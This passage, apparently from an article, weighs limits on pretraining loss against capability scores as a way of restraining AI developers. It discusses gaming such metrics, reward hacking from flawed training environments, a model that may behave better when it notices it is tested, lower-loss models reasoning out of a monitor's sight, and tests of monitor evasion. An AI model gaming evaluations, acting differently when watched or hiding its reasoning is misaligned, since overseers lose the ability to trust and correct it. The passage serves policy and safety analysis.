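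Kaplan also argues that developers could make the loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't predict one token after another. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. By contrast, a developer can lower its score on a capability index only by damaging the product or misreporting its abilities. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks like this, but not to agree on whether every unusual training method counts as cheating. Davidmanheim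 thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward intensive reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. A flaw in one of thousands of training environments can teach a model to pursue scores instead of the intended goal. He compares four Claude models that went through similar later training. Their misalignment scores in an automated audit, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. It is weak evidence because the largest model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. However, OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies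 that the models monitoring them can improve too.

A limit of either kind leaves developers free to keep finding better training methods. Suppose they stop at a loss limit for two years while software efficiency triples each year. When the limit lifts, the same compute can do what would have taken nine times as much before, and with an exponent of 0.15 the reducible loss can fall by 28% in a single training run. Larsen and colleagues consider this accumulated progress a major weakness of the proposal, because it could also leak to a developer outside the agreement. They still favor the proposal because a delay is useful in itself, but they would prefer to add limits on algorithmic research. If most of the improvement comes from data, those limits would have to cover dataset preparation as well.

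Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would add capability scores measured after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests a waiting period before a company uses a new internal model for that research. Outside evaluators would check the results, with access similar to employees', which both companies have promised. This access also matters for the loss limit, because only someone who can inspect the training data and method can tell whether a high loss reflects a weaker model or a recipe chosen to satisfy the limit.
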